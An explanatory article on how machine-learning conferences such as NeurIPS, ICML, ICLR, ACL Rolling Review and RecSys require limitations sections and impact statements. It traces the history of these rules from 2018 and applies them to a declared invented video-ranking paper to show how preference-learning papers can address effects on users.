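# Limitations and social impact statements in machine-learning papers, and how they should cover the effects of preference-learning systems on users

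## Impact statements and preference-learning systems: the basics

In the limitations section of a machine-learning paper, the authors say where their claims stop holding and what they did not test. In the impact statement, they discuss the good and bad effects their work could have on society. Most large machine-learning conferences require or at least prompt authors to write one or both, but the rules differ by venue.

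Preference learning means estimating what people want from their choices, ratings or behaviour. Video apps and social networks use it to decide what each person sees next, and AI companies use it to shape how chatbots answer. A research paper on such a system usually reports how well a model predicts choices people have already made. A service later built on that model may wrongly infer what its users want, for instance, or gradually change their tastes. Limitations sections and impact statements have to address such effects, but the usual experiments provide no data on them.

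### How a conference reviews a paper

In machine learning, conferences serve much of the purpose that journals serve in other sciences. A committee of researchers reads each paper and decides whether to accept it. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest, accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 valid submissions to its main track in 2025, or 24.52 percent, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

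NeurIPS (2026) requires authors, in its main-track handbook, to submit a single file without their names on it. The file contains up to nine pages of main text, then references, any appendices, and a paper checklist, a form where authors answer set questions about their work and justify each answer. The reviewers are other researchers, some with papers of their own in the same round. Each reviewer writes an assessment, grades the paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, and gives an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). In its reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to consider, as part of quality, whether the authors are "careful and honest" about the strengths and weaknesses of their work.

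An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of submissions, then turns the reviews into a recommendation. *Refining the Review Cycle* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes an extra step that the conference tried that year, in which area chairs wrote a first summary judgement before the authors replied, so that authors knew which objections mattered most. Under the NeurIPS (2026) calendar, authors received their reviews on 22 July and had until 27 July to answer them. Authors, reviewers and the area chair then had a week of discussion, and the reviewers and area chair talked for another week without the authors. Area chairs and senior area chairs make the decisions together.

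A reviewer or area chair can raise an ethics flag at any point to mark a submission that may breach the conference's code of ethics. Reviewers with ethics expertise then comment on the paper. They cannot reject it, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases.

The timetable limits how much review can improve a paper about users. During the five-day reply period, authors may report new results but may not revise the paper, and reviewers judge the original submission. Five days is often enough to rerun a computation, but rarely enough to recruit people, show them a new ranking and see how it affects them. If a reviewer asks how a system affects its users and the authors have not already studied the question, they can usually only admit the gap and describe it properly in the final version, for which NeurIPS allows one more page.

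### A limit of the study or an effect on society

Suppose researchers test a video-ranking model on the records of one app in one country. Its unknown accuracy elsewhere is a limitation, even if no company ever uses the model. A service using the model might also keep teenagers watching later into the night, which is a possible effect on society that testing the model on every app in the world would not rule out.

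A limitation is a fact about the study and how far its evidence reaches, while a social effect is something that happens to people when someone uses the work. More testing can reduce a limitation or reveal a harmful effect, but removing the effect requires changing the system's design or how people use it.

Limitations and social impacts overlap when an effect is plausible but nobody has measured it. A paper should note the missing measurement in its limitations section and use its impact statement to explain why the effect is expected and who would bear it. Venues differ in how strictly they separate the two. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service for computational-linguistics conferences, requires a section titled "Limitations" and lists ethical considerations separately, whereas the NeurIPS review form covers limitations and implications in one question.

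### How a recommender learns from its users

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. It works in a cycle that begins with logging what users do. Whenever the service shows someone a video, it records the video, the time, how long the person watched, and whether they liked it, shared it or swiped past. The user's recorded behaviour is known as engagement. *UniFormer*, a paper on ranking models, reports tests on a short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users and over 50 billion new log entries a day (*UniFormer*, 2026).

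Raw behaviour is not labelled as approval or disapproval, so engineers write a rule to label it. On the short-video service in *RECAP* (2026), a video counts as viewed if the person watched for more than seven seconds or reached the end. A video that appeared on the screen but met neither condition counts as a negative.

Next comes the fitting of a model. Given a user's history and an item, the model outputs a prediction, such as the probability that this user will like this video. Engineers adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the log as closely as they can manage. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced together the usual design from company posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents. They found that most platforms merge several predictions into one score for each user *u* and item *i*, chiefly a weighted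 sum:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = w_1 \Pr(\text{like}) + w_2 \Pr(\text{comment}) + w_3 \Pr(\text{share}) + \dots$$

A weight can be negative, such as the one on the probability that the user will click "See Fewer Posts Like This". Platforms also add other terms, such as a penalty for items that look like low-quality news. Some companies let an algorithm tune the weights towards a single target, such as retention (whether users keep coming back).

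The service then ranks the items by score and shows the user those at the top. Scoring every item for every user would take too much computation, so the service first selects a smaller set. In Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* (2025), a lightweight model selects about 1,000 videos for a user, and the system then scores the top 200 for relevance and ranks them. The score is based partly on a prediction of how long the user will watch. X ranks posts in a similar way. The code it released in January 2026 uses predicted probabilities of engagement, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

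The system logs what the user does with those items, and the next version of the model trains on that log. This can happen very quickly. At Yandex Music, a subscription streaming service, the system gathers listening events over a 15-minute window and delivers a new model to users every 10 minutes, according to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026). The median delay between a person skipping a song and a model that has learned from the skip is 45 minutes. Researchers imitate these repeated updates when they test on stored data. For the *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026), they split a stream of TikTok records into 47 consecutive parts, sampled 2.6 million training examples from each, and trained on the parts in order, starting each round from the previous round's model.

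A feedback loop occurs when a system's output shapes behaviour that then becomes its training data. This happens in every recommender that retrains on its own log.

### From comparisons to scores

Some models learn from pairwise comparisons instead of from single likes or views. A pairwise comparison is a record that a person chose one of two options over the other. The standard way to turn many such records into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each option a score *s* and sets the probability that a person chooses A over B to the logistic function, written σ, of the difference between the scores:

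$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Say video A has a score of 1.5 and video B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that the user will choose A roughly 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 2 gives 88. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, only differences between scores matter, so a score of 1.5 means nothing on its own.

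Nobody observes the scores directly, so a computer estimates them. It starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the choice the person made, and adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the user chose A and 1.31 if the user chose B. The less probable choice, B, also leads to an adjustment about 2.7 times as large. After enough pairs, the scores settle where the adjustments cancel out.

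In a personalised recommender, the score depends on the user as well as the item, so it can rank the same two videos in opposite orders for two people. Engineers often use this penalty without naming it. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) notes that it appears across ranking and preference learning as a "pairwise logistic objective".

Chatbot developers apply the same formula to answers. Lambert describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions. They then collect human judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and use the Bradley-Terry penalty to fit a reward model, typically a language model altered to output a single number. Finally, they let the chatbot generate answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. If people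 give ratings, such as marks out of five, developers can fit the score to the ratings or treat the higher-rated answer as the chosen one. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is now one part of a longer training process that also rewards models for answers a computer can check. In the method's standard form, the score depends only on the prompt and the answer, so the same scale applies to every user.

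### The example paper

The *example paper* is invented, figures included, but each of its parts is ordinary. It proposes a new model for ranking short videos. Its data come from a video app's public log, which lists the videos the app showed each user and how many seconds the user watched each one. The paper forms pairs of videos for each user and marks the one the user watched longer as the chosen one. It fits the model to most of the pairs with the Bradley-Terry penalty and keeps the rest for testing. The new model orders 71 percent of the test pairs correctly, against 68 percent for the best earlier method, and the paper reports that the new model predicts users' preferences better.

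Real papers work much like the example paper. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses a log from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, with 1,411 users and 3,327 videos. It measures preference by the share of a video that someone watched and generates pairwise data from that. *Personalized Tree-Based Progressive Regression Model for Watch-Time Prediction in Short Video Recommendation* (2025) uses a larger Kuaishou log, KuaiRec, with 7,176 users and about 12.5 million showings of videos. One of its two metrics, XAUC, measures whether the predicted order of two records matches the order of their true watch times. *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation* (2025) includes a metric close to the example paper's, which measures how well a model orders each user's videos by watch time.

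All the evidence in the example paper comes from offline evaluation, which tests a system on previously recorded behaviour without showing its output to anyone. The app's existing recommender, rather than the new model, picked the videos in the log.

Companies that run a service can also conduct a field experiment, or A/B test, which is a randomised test on people using the real product. *Generative Regression Based Watch Time Prediction for Short-Video Recommendation* (2024) reports offline tests followed by six days of live use, in which viewing time rose by 0.129 percent and average app use per person by 0.087 percent. It describes a gain of 0.1 percent as significant for a mature system. In the *Sona Technical Report*, the new recommender raised listening time on smart speakers by 6.30 percent and likes by 11.42 percent. Such experiments measure an effect on people, but that effect is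 greater use of the service, and the figures do not show whether people were glad of the extra minutes.

The example paper does not even include usage figures. A gain of three percentage points on old records does not show whether the video a user watched longer is the one they would have said they wanted (their stated preference), or whether some weeks of the new ranking would change what they want (a preference shift). Because the gain is an average, it also does not show how well the model works for people whose tastes are rare in the log, or which users' wishes prevail when the model has to fit many users at once. A fixed log also cannot show how the model would behave after retraining on viewing that its own rankings had steered.

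## How conferences came to require impact and limitations sections

### The 2018 proposal

In March 2018, twelve computing researchers proposed in a blog post that peer reviewers should make authors discuss the harm their work might do. The researchers belonged to the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society. Three years later they reposted the proposal as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021).

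Hecht and colleagues complained that computing researchers promise benefits to society in their papers and grant applications but almost never mention harms. Researchers who automate part of a job, for instance, mention the tedious work they are removing but not the people who do it for a living. Hecht and colleagues compared this to doctors writing about a treatment's benefits but not its side effects. Reviewers already decide what gets published, so they could correct the habit without any new institution. They could start with the next paper they review and cite the post as their reason.

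Under the proposal, reviewers would require authors to "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Authors would have to give grounds for each effect, usually by citing research or reputable journalism. The group suggested, as a first test of what was "reasonable", that authors should address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. Harms from recommender systems would have met that test easily, since the group's list included the spread of false information on social media and designs that erode attention. The group cited a post by two Facebook researchers, on whether time spent on social media is bad for people, as a model of candour.

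The group opposed rejecting papers because of their potential harm. It argued that if a paper seemed likely to do more harm than good, its authors should describe technologies or policies that could offset the damage. If nothing could, the conference should still publish the paper, but employers should count a record of such projects against a researcher, much as they would plagiarism. The group was stricter about grants because it believed taxpayers should not fund research that hurts them.

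Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can predict every use of a technology. They also expected authors and reviewers to disagree about what counts as a harm, but answered that reviewers usually needed only to see the effects listed, not to agree on how to judge them. They expected some early papers to be treated unfairly while standards settled, and some authors to paste in boilerplate, which they discouraged but thought was better than saying nothing.

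The public reaction was much as they expected. Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018) quoted one commenter who wrote, "Engineers are not philosophers and should not be placed in this role." Zhedong Zheng, a doctoral student working on software that follows a person from one camera to another, told Axios that bad actors can always misuse new technology and that researchers "cannot control them". Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, called the reluctance to discuss consequences "frankly shocking". Joseph Redmon, another doctoral student, had already added a note on possible harm to a computer vision paper after a member of the military told him how useful his algorithm would be for analysing drone footage.

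### The NeurIPS mandate of 2020

Two years later, in 2020, NeurIPS made a version of the proposal compulsory. Every submission needed a section on the work's ethical aspects and future consequences for society, good and bad. The NeurIPS communications chair said the statements would appear with the papers, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*.

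In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) said that the section did not count towards the eight-page limit and that accepted papers had to keep it. It suggested that authors cover possible benefits, possible harms and what might happen if the system failed, and referred them for guidance to Hecht and colleagues' paper and a post from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group then at Oxford. Authors whose work was very theoretical, or too general for any particular application, could write that the discussion did not apply. NeurIPS supplied a sentence for theoretical papers: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence".

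No paper could be rejected solely because of its impact statement. But the call for papers allowed rejection of the work itself on ethical grounds, "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", as quoted in Ofer's LessWrong post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to…*.

Reviewers first judged whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work, answering yes, no or only partially. They then flagged any ethical concerns, such as methods or data that reinforce unfair bias, or a primary purpose of causing harm. NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) instructed them to keep this flag separate from their score. A flag led to an ethics review only if the area chair shared the concern.

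NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions in 2020, but only flagged papers with strong technical reviews reached the ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that there were 13. NeurIPS rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the broader-impact section or remove problematic datasets.

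Most authors never learned whether anyone had considered their statement. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper. Of those who submitted, more than 75 percent believed that the statements had played no part in the decision, and almost 90 percent found it unclear how reviewers would assess them. Most had spent less than two hours on theirs. One remarked, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued having to think about the consequences of their research, and 92 percent of respondents said that examples of good statements would have helped. The survey went out through email lists, Slack channels and social media, so it probably drew people with strong feelings about the rule and is better evidence of the range of reactions than of how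 common each one was.

### Benefits and risks that Prunkl and colleagues foresaw

Prunkl and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, published their assessment in February 2021, when there was little experience of the NeurIPS requirement, so they looked at older schemes. Institutional review boards, the committees that approve research on human subjects, examine a project before it begins and deal mainly with risks to the participants. Funding bodies also ask early, but mostly about benefits. The NeurIPS requirement was broader than either, since it covered both the benefits and risks of the work, including its later uses, but authors wrote the statement after they had finished the research.

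One hoped-for benefit was earlier warning of risks. Researchers know the technical weaknesses of their own methods and may spot a risky application before regulators do. That would give other researchers time to work on a remedy and policymakers time to act. Writing the statements might also lead some authors to choose different projects. A collection of statements could show where researchers agreed or disagreed about a risk.

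Prunkl and colleagues also warned that statements could be uninformative, biased or too speculative. A short paragraph might trivialise the subject by suggesting that anyone can quickly work out a technology's social consequences. Readers might take an incomplete list of risks as reassurance. Authors who found the task pointless could come to resent research ethics in general, and the community could split along political or institutional lines. A compulsory section at the end of a paper could also make ethics seem like an afterthought. The UK's main research funder had dropped its separate impact section because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself.

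Prunkl and colleagues traced these risks partly to incentives. A good statement takes time, and an author facing a deadline gains more by improving the experiments. Authors employed by a company also have a reason to write about minor risks, because their employer may not want its product's dangers described frankly in print. This matters particularly for recommender systems, since much of the research comes from the companies that run them. Prunkl and colleagues recommended clearer guidance, a stated purpose, open review procedures and prizes for good statements. They also thought conferences should keep the requirement only if its benefits turned out to outweigh its drawbacks.

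### The 2021 checklist and its ethics review

NeurIPS kept the stand-alone section for one year. The 2021 programme chairs concluded from the previous year's feedback that authors wanted more guidance about responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. They responded with a paper checklist, which they explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). It combined the broader-impact requirement with a reproducibility checklist that the conference had used since 2019, and added other questions, including whether the authors had described the limitations of their work.

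Authors could now discuss negative effects wherever they fitted best, but within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. Authors had to complete the checklist but could answer "no" to a question, and the chairs promised to tell reviewers to reward openness about limitations and harms. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) describes how NeurIPS went from requiring authors to discuss social impact to encouraging it. The checklist also dropped the request for positive effects, which authors had usually mentioned without much prompting.

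The conference expanded its ethics review in the same year. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021), the organisers report that they recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them every flagged paper, whatever its chances of acceptance, because they wanted the reviews to educate authors rather than police them. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9 percent. The most common reasons were possible harmful applications or impacts (52 papers) and privacy and security (51). NeurIPS accepted eight papers on ethical conditions, which their authors met, and rejected one on ethical grounds because its authors could not have made the necessary changes in time. The ethics reviewers usually just asked for more discussion in the paper.

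Which papers reached them depended heavily on chance. Only one reviewer had flagged the paper in 97 percent of flagged cases. As part of a wider experiment, NeurIPS had also sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other 22, but they had only three papers in common. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the committees did agree to some extent on what deserved attention.

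The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. Among papers with two ethics reviews, the reviewers split in about 26 percent of cases, and both saw no ethical issue in about 35 percent. Some flags were unrelated to ethics, such as complaints about badly presented results. The organisers also had to run keyword searches late in the process to find papers that reviewers had missed, including some that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons.

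Bengio and colleagues also found that authors' checklist answers, which pointed to relevant passages, did not give ethics reviewers enough information, so many had to read the whole paper. They noted that separate sections on limitations and negative impact would have made the job easier, though NeurIPS had just stopped requiring one. Their list of common problems included fake content, face and voice recognition, withdrawn datasets, and poor treatment of data labelers, but not the effects of a recommender on its users. A paper on video ranking built from an ordinary public log has none of the usual warning signs, so its authors could not count on ethics review to catch a missing discussion of users.

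### Limitations sections in language research, and ICML's rule

Computational linguists separately made the limitations section compulsory. It had been optional until the 2022 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) and the 2023 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) required one in every accepted paper, according to *What Limits Us* (Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues, 2026). ACL Rolling Review adopted the policy in December 2023, extending it to all the main ACL conferences, and nearly all accepted papers have complied.

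A limitations section is easier to write than an impact statement because authors know which languages, datasets and models they tested. They can write most of it from their own records without predicting anything. The two traditions influenced each other. The designers of the NeurIPS checklist borrowed from the ethics questions of a North American computational-linguistics conference, and ACL Rolling Review later based much of its responsible-research checklist on the NeurIPS one.

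In its 2023 guidelines, which it based on the NeurIPS checklist, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML, 2023) asked authors whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. In its call for papers for the 2024 conference, ICML began requiring a statement of broader impact in a separate section at the end of the paper, a format NeurIPS had abandoned three years earlier. ICML offered a stock sentence to authors who felt they had nothing particular to say, but warned that the statement would be visible if a reviewer later flagged the paper.

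### Can authors foresee the effects of their work?

The oldest objection to these rules is that researchers cannot know what other people will do with a method. Supporters reply that the rules don't require this. Hecht and colleagues limited the duty to "reasonable" impacts, and NeurIPS exempted theoretical work with no foreseeable effect on society. Hecht and colleagues added that researchers already make predictions when they promise that their work will do some good, so they can put the same effort into predicting harms. Many harms were also visible well in advance. They argued, for example, that it had been obvious for years that self-driving vehicles could put drivers out of work.

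The strength of this reply depends on how close the research is to a product. The example paper proposes a way to rank short videos, so it is easy to see how a video app would use it. The uses of a new general method for training neural networks are harder to foresee, because it could end up in a medical scanner, a weapon or a music service. Prunkl and colleagues accept that predicting the uses of such foundational work is notoriously hard, even for social scientists who specialise in this. For such papers, the sentence NeurIPS supplied may be the best statement available.

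Zheng's point about misuse concerns control over how people use his software. Axios pointed out that it could help a government track its citizens or a mother find a lost child. Both uses are easy to foresee, and his inability to prevent them is no reason to leave them out of a paper.

Lack of training is a more serious difficulty, and there is some evidence of it from outside computing. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British pilot study in which nanoscience researchers applying for a grant had to list the potential environmental, health and social impacts of their projects. Very few mentioned environmental effects and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about smaller risks such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought specialists from other fields into their projects, which suggests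 that people building a system can miss effects that a specialist would foresee.

Jessica Hullman (2024), in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, argued that the rules rest on two conflicting assumptions, that social consequences are difficult enough to need careful thought and that people who have never considered them will describe them well. She suggested that authors cite existing critical research in the related work section and add their own thoughts only where that research leaves a gap. Her colleague Priyanka Nanayakkara pointed out that the rules imply authors are uniquely placed to comment on possible harms before release. Hullman granted that authors know their work in more detail than most critics, but thought this assumption overlooked their incentives and lack of training. A commenter on the post predicted that authors would copy the same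 few critical citations from one paper to the next.

For preference-learning systems, Hullman's suggestion seems the better starting point. The intended use is clear, and researchers have already studied what such systems do to people, so authors can look up the likely effects instead of inventing them. But they cannot learn from the literature how large the effects are in their own system. One could foresee that the example paper's ranking, which is based on watch time, might keep some people watching longer than they would like. Finding out how many people, and for how much longer, would require a study with users, which none of these conferences made a condition of publication.

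## What conferences and reviewers ask for in 2026

In 2026, authors can meet every large machine-learning conference's rules on limitations and social impact without collecting any data on users. ICML requires all authors to write about effects on society, while ACL Rolling Review requires all authors to write about limitations. NeurIPS asks about both in its checklist and lets authors choose where to discuss them. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) only recommends an ethics statement, and only for papers that raise ethical questions.

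The table compares the four. The ICLR rules are for its 2027 conference, which took submissions in September 2026. A desk rejection is a rejection by the organisers without a full review.

| Venue | What it requires | Where it goes | Counts towards the page limit? | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | A paper checklist with questions on limitations and broader impacts | Checklist at the end of the file; discussion anywhere in the paper | Checklist no; discussion in the main text yes | Desk rejection if there is no checklist |
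| ICML 2026 | An impact statement, which can be a stock sentence | Separate section at the end, before the references | No | Rejection without review, under a general rule for papers that break its policies |
| ICLR 2027 | No statement on limitations or impact; an ethics statement is optional | End of the main text, before the references | No, but one page at most | Nothing |
| ACL Rolling Review | A section titled "Limitations" and a checklist that covers limitations and risks | Section in the paper; checklist in the submission form | No | Possible desk rejection |

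### The NeurIPS checklist questions

The NeurIPS checklist has 16 questions. Authors answer each with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and add a justification of one or two sentences, even for "N/A". After a "Yes", they should name the section that contains the material. NeurIPS shows the answers to reviewers, area chairs and ethics reviewers, and publishes the final version with the paper.

The limitations question is whether the paper discusses the work's limitations. "No" means that the work has limitations but the paper does not discuss them. "N/A" means that the work has none, and few experimental papers could truthfully give that answer. NeurIPS encourages a separate limitations section but does not require one. It asks authors to identify their strong assumptions, consider how these might fail in practice, and explain what would follow. They should also consider how well the results generalize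 if they tested on only a few datasets, what affects the method's performance, and any problems with privacy or fairness.

The example paper's strongest assumption is that a user preferred whichever video they watched longer. Under this guidance, the paper should explain when that might be false and how that would affect the ranking. It should also state that all the data came from one app.

The same assumption causes trouble with the checklist's first question, whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match the paper's contributions. The example paper claims to predict preferences better, but its authors tested only whether the model could order videos by watch time. NeurIPS warns that reviewers will not take a "No" or "N/A" answer to this question well. Narrowing the claim would be better than leaving it and adding a caveat several pages later.

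In the broader-impacts question, NeurIPS asks whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. The 2021 version had dropped the positive effects. "N/A" means the work has no effect on society, and authors who answer "N/A" or "No" must explain why. NeurIPS expects much of the research it publishes to be far from any application, so it asks authors to point out harms only where the work has a direct path to them. For example, authors who improve image generators might mention that faked images can be used for disinformation, but authors who present a general method for training neural networks need not. The example paper clearly has a direct path to harm.

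NeurIPS asks authors to consider harm from a system that works as intended, from one that gives wrong results, and from misuse. If a company used the example paper's model, correct predictions of watch time might keep some people watching longer than they would like. Wrong predictions might keep users from seeing videos they would have enjoyed, and someone could misuse the system by making misleading videos designed to score well. The harm from correct predictions is the easiest to overlook, because the paper treats accuracy as a success.

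NeurIPS's examples of harm include disinformation, surveillance, unfair decisions and breaches of privacy, but not overuse or changes in what people want. Its suggested remedies are slightly more relevant to preference-learning systems, since they include ways to monitor how a system learns from feedback over time.

Authors still do not need a section titled "broader impacts", and NeurIPS lets them put some of the discussion in the supplementary material where appropriate. Any discussion of social effects in the main text leaves less space for the experiments. The rules are looser in the track for datasets and evaluation methods, where limitations count towards the nine pages but broader impacts can go in an appendix.

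### Harms in the NeurIPS Code of Ethics

Another checklist question is whether the research conforms in every respect to the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. Oddly, "N/A" here means that the authors have not read the Code. In it, NeurIPS asks authors to be open about the known or expected consequences of their research and lists eight areas of particular concern:

- safety
- security
- discrimination
- surveillance
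- deception and harassment
- the environment
- human rights
- bias and fairness

The guidance on bias and fairness applies to almost any recommender. NeurIPS asks authors to look for biases or gaps in their data and models that could disadvantage people of, for instance, a certain gender, race or sexuality. The example paper's average accuracy would not reveal such a problem. The Code's guidance on discrimination covers access to services such as education and credit, so it matters most for systems that recommend things like jobs, courses or loans.

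Surveillance is relevant to recommenders because they use detailed records of what people do. Under the Code, researchers should check local law before they collect or analyse bulk surveillance data, and must not use surveillance to predict protected characteristics such as sexuality. The Code does not define surveillance data, so authors have to decide whether a viewing log qualifies. A log of what someone watches late at night may well reveal their sexuality, even if nobody trained a model to predict it.

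The NeurIPS category of deception and harassment includes tools that could influence political processes or promote hate speech. A recommender can spread such material without writing it. The environmental clause covers research that increases "societal consumption", which many shopping recommenders are designed to do. Safety covers injury through side effects as well as misuse, so it would include a feed that pushes extreme dieting videos to someone with an eating disorder. Human rights include privacy and health, so they overlap with several of these concerns. Security is less relevant to how a recommender affects what its users want.

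The eight areas on the list do not include changing or misreading people's preferences, or keeping people on an app longer than they would like. Authors still have to discuss such effects if they expect them, because the general duty to disclose consequences is wider than the list. But an author who treats the list as a form to fill in could complete it without considering whether users are glad of what the system shows them.

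The Code also covers how researchers do their work. Authors should assess how well a dataset represents its intended population, and should not use datasets that their creators have withdrawn. If a technical system interacts directly with human participants, authors must follow their institution's review process, or an equivalent if there is none. This protects participants, but a team that tests its ranking on people takes on duties that a team using only existing records may avoid.

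### ICML's compulsory statement

ICML requires a statement of the work's potential broader impact, including "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". The statement goes next to the acknowledgements and does not count towards the main paper's eight-page limit.

Many authors can meet this requirement by copying a stock statement that begins, "This paper presents work whose goal is to advance the field of machine learning." The authors then say their work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML allows this when the consequences are the well-established ones of advancing machine learning. But it encourages authors to consider whether anything deserves more discussion, since the statement "will be apparent if the paper is later flagged for ethics review".

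The warning gives authors some reason to write more when their paper is risky. If an ethics reviewer later finds an obvious harm, the authors will already have declared that they saw nothing worth highlighting. But the incentive is weak for a paper on video ranking, because the authors face that embarrassment only if somebody flags the paper.

In *Research Ethics*, ICML expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their method, data or application, and to explain their decisions. It strongly encourages them to suggest remedies where feasible. They need not cover speculative risks comprehensively, such as those from unforeseeable uses of a general-purpose method.

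By that standard, the stock statement is a poor fit for the example paper, because its authors know the application and the possible harms come from the objective they trained the model to optimize. The exemption covers the usual consequences of machine learning in general. Encouraging people to watch more videos is a consequence of this particular kind of system, so it isn't exempt, even if everyone already knows the risks of watch-time ranking.

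ICML also makes authors responsible for complying with the European Union's AI Act where it applies. The banned practices that ICML lists include systems that manipulate people's decisions subliminally or deceptively, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability to influence behaviour. Both bans apply if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Predicting which of two videos a person will watch longer is not in itself deceptive. A system designed to detect when teenagers find it hardest to stop watching, and to show them more videos at that moment, would raise a much more serious legal question.

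### Ethics statements at ICLR and limitations at ACL Rolling Review

For its 2027 conference, as for 2026, ICLR asks for an ethics statement only from authors who feel that their paper raises questions under its Code of Ethics. Suitable topics include research on human subjects, potentially harmful applications, bias, privacy and conflicts of interest. All authors must read the Code and acknowledge it when they submit. The only compulsory statement for 2027 is about authors' use of AI tools.

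ICLR lets authors revise their papers in response to criticism before the decision, whereas NeurIPS authors can only promise revisions. For the 2027 conference, ICLR published the reviews on 29 October and let authors revise until 11 November, with a tenth page for new results or discussion. During that time, anyone logged in to the reviewing site could comment under their own name, so a specialist outside the committee could point out a harm the paper had missed in time for the authors to add it.

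ACL Rolling Review has the strictest rules on limitations. It requires a section that does not count towards the page limit and may only discuss limitations, without new experiments, figures or analysis. This stops authors from using the extra space to extend the paper, but measurements of a harm must also go elsewhere. Authors can add a section on ethical considerations, which is also exempt from the page limit.

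ACL Rolling Review asks authors in its checklist whether they have described the limitations of their work and discussed its potential risks. They must give a section number with each "yes" and a justification with each "no". Some authors answer "yes" to everything, including questions irrelevant to their paper. Since December 2024, a badly completed checklist can lead to desk rejection.

ACL Rolling Review's guidance on risks is similar to that of NeurIPS, but it also asks authors to consider whether their work benefits some people while harming others, excludes certain groups, or affects vulnerable communities. These questions suit preference learning because a system that fits most users better can still fit others worse.

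For papers that use human raters, as many chatbot studies do, ACL Rolling Review also asks for the full instructions that raters received, how the researchers recruited and paid them, and their basic demographic and geographic characteristics. If a chatbot learns from a few hundred people's ratings, readers need these details to judge whose preferences it has learned. Approval from an institution's ethics board does not excuse authors from discussing social impact.

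### RecSys, the main recommender conference

The example paper would fit best at the ACM Conference on Recommender Systems (RecSys). Its 2026 *Call for Contributions* does not require a limitations section or an impact statement, but it links to a short, optional checklist for strengthening a paper.

RecSys asks authors to discuss the implications of their findings "for RecSys and other fields". That could include effects on users, but a paragraph about future algorithms would also satisfy the request. Authors who report research on human subjects must state what regulatory review it went through, or explain why there was none. The programme chairs can reject papers that "uncritically present outcomes or implications that disadvantage marginalized communities", perpetuate harmful stereotypes or use unethical methods. Fairness, safety and societal impact are among the conference's listed topics,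 but listing them does not require papers on other topics to discuss them.

For papers like the example paper, the most useful RecSys rule is that the evaluation must match the claims, whether the authors use simulations, offline evaluation, A/B tests or controlled experiments with users. A reviewer could reasonably object that a test on old watch times does not support a claim about what users prefer. The authors would then have to change the claim or find better evidence, even though nobody had asked them for an impact statement.

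In 2025, RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems, referred authors to a guide to the 2020 NeurIPS impact statement as non-binding advice on assessing the impact of their work. Its 2026 overview for main-track authors omits that advice. These authors also get no extra space to discuss impact, since a long paper's eight pages include appendices and acknowledgements. RecSys therefore asks authors for less on this subject than NeurIPS, ICML or ACL Rolling Review does.

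### Instructions to reviewers

NeurIPS asks reviewers to say whether the authors have adequately addressed the limitations and implications of their work, and to suggest improvements if they haven't. It also encourages reviewers to consider whether anything important is missing, and reminds them that a "no" on the checklist is not usually a reason to reject a paper. It says that authors who are open about limitations and possible harm "should be rewarded rather than punished".

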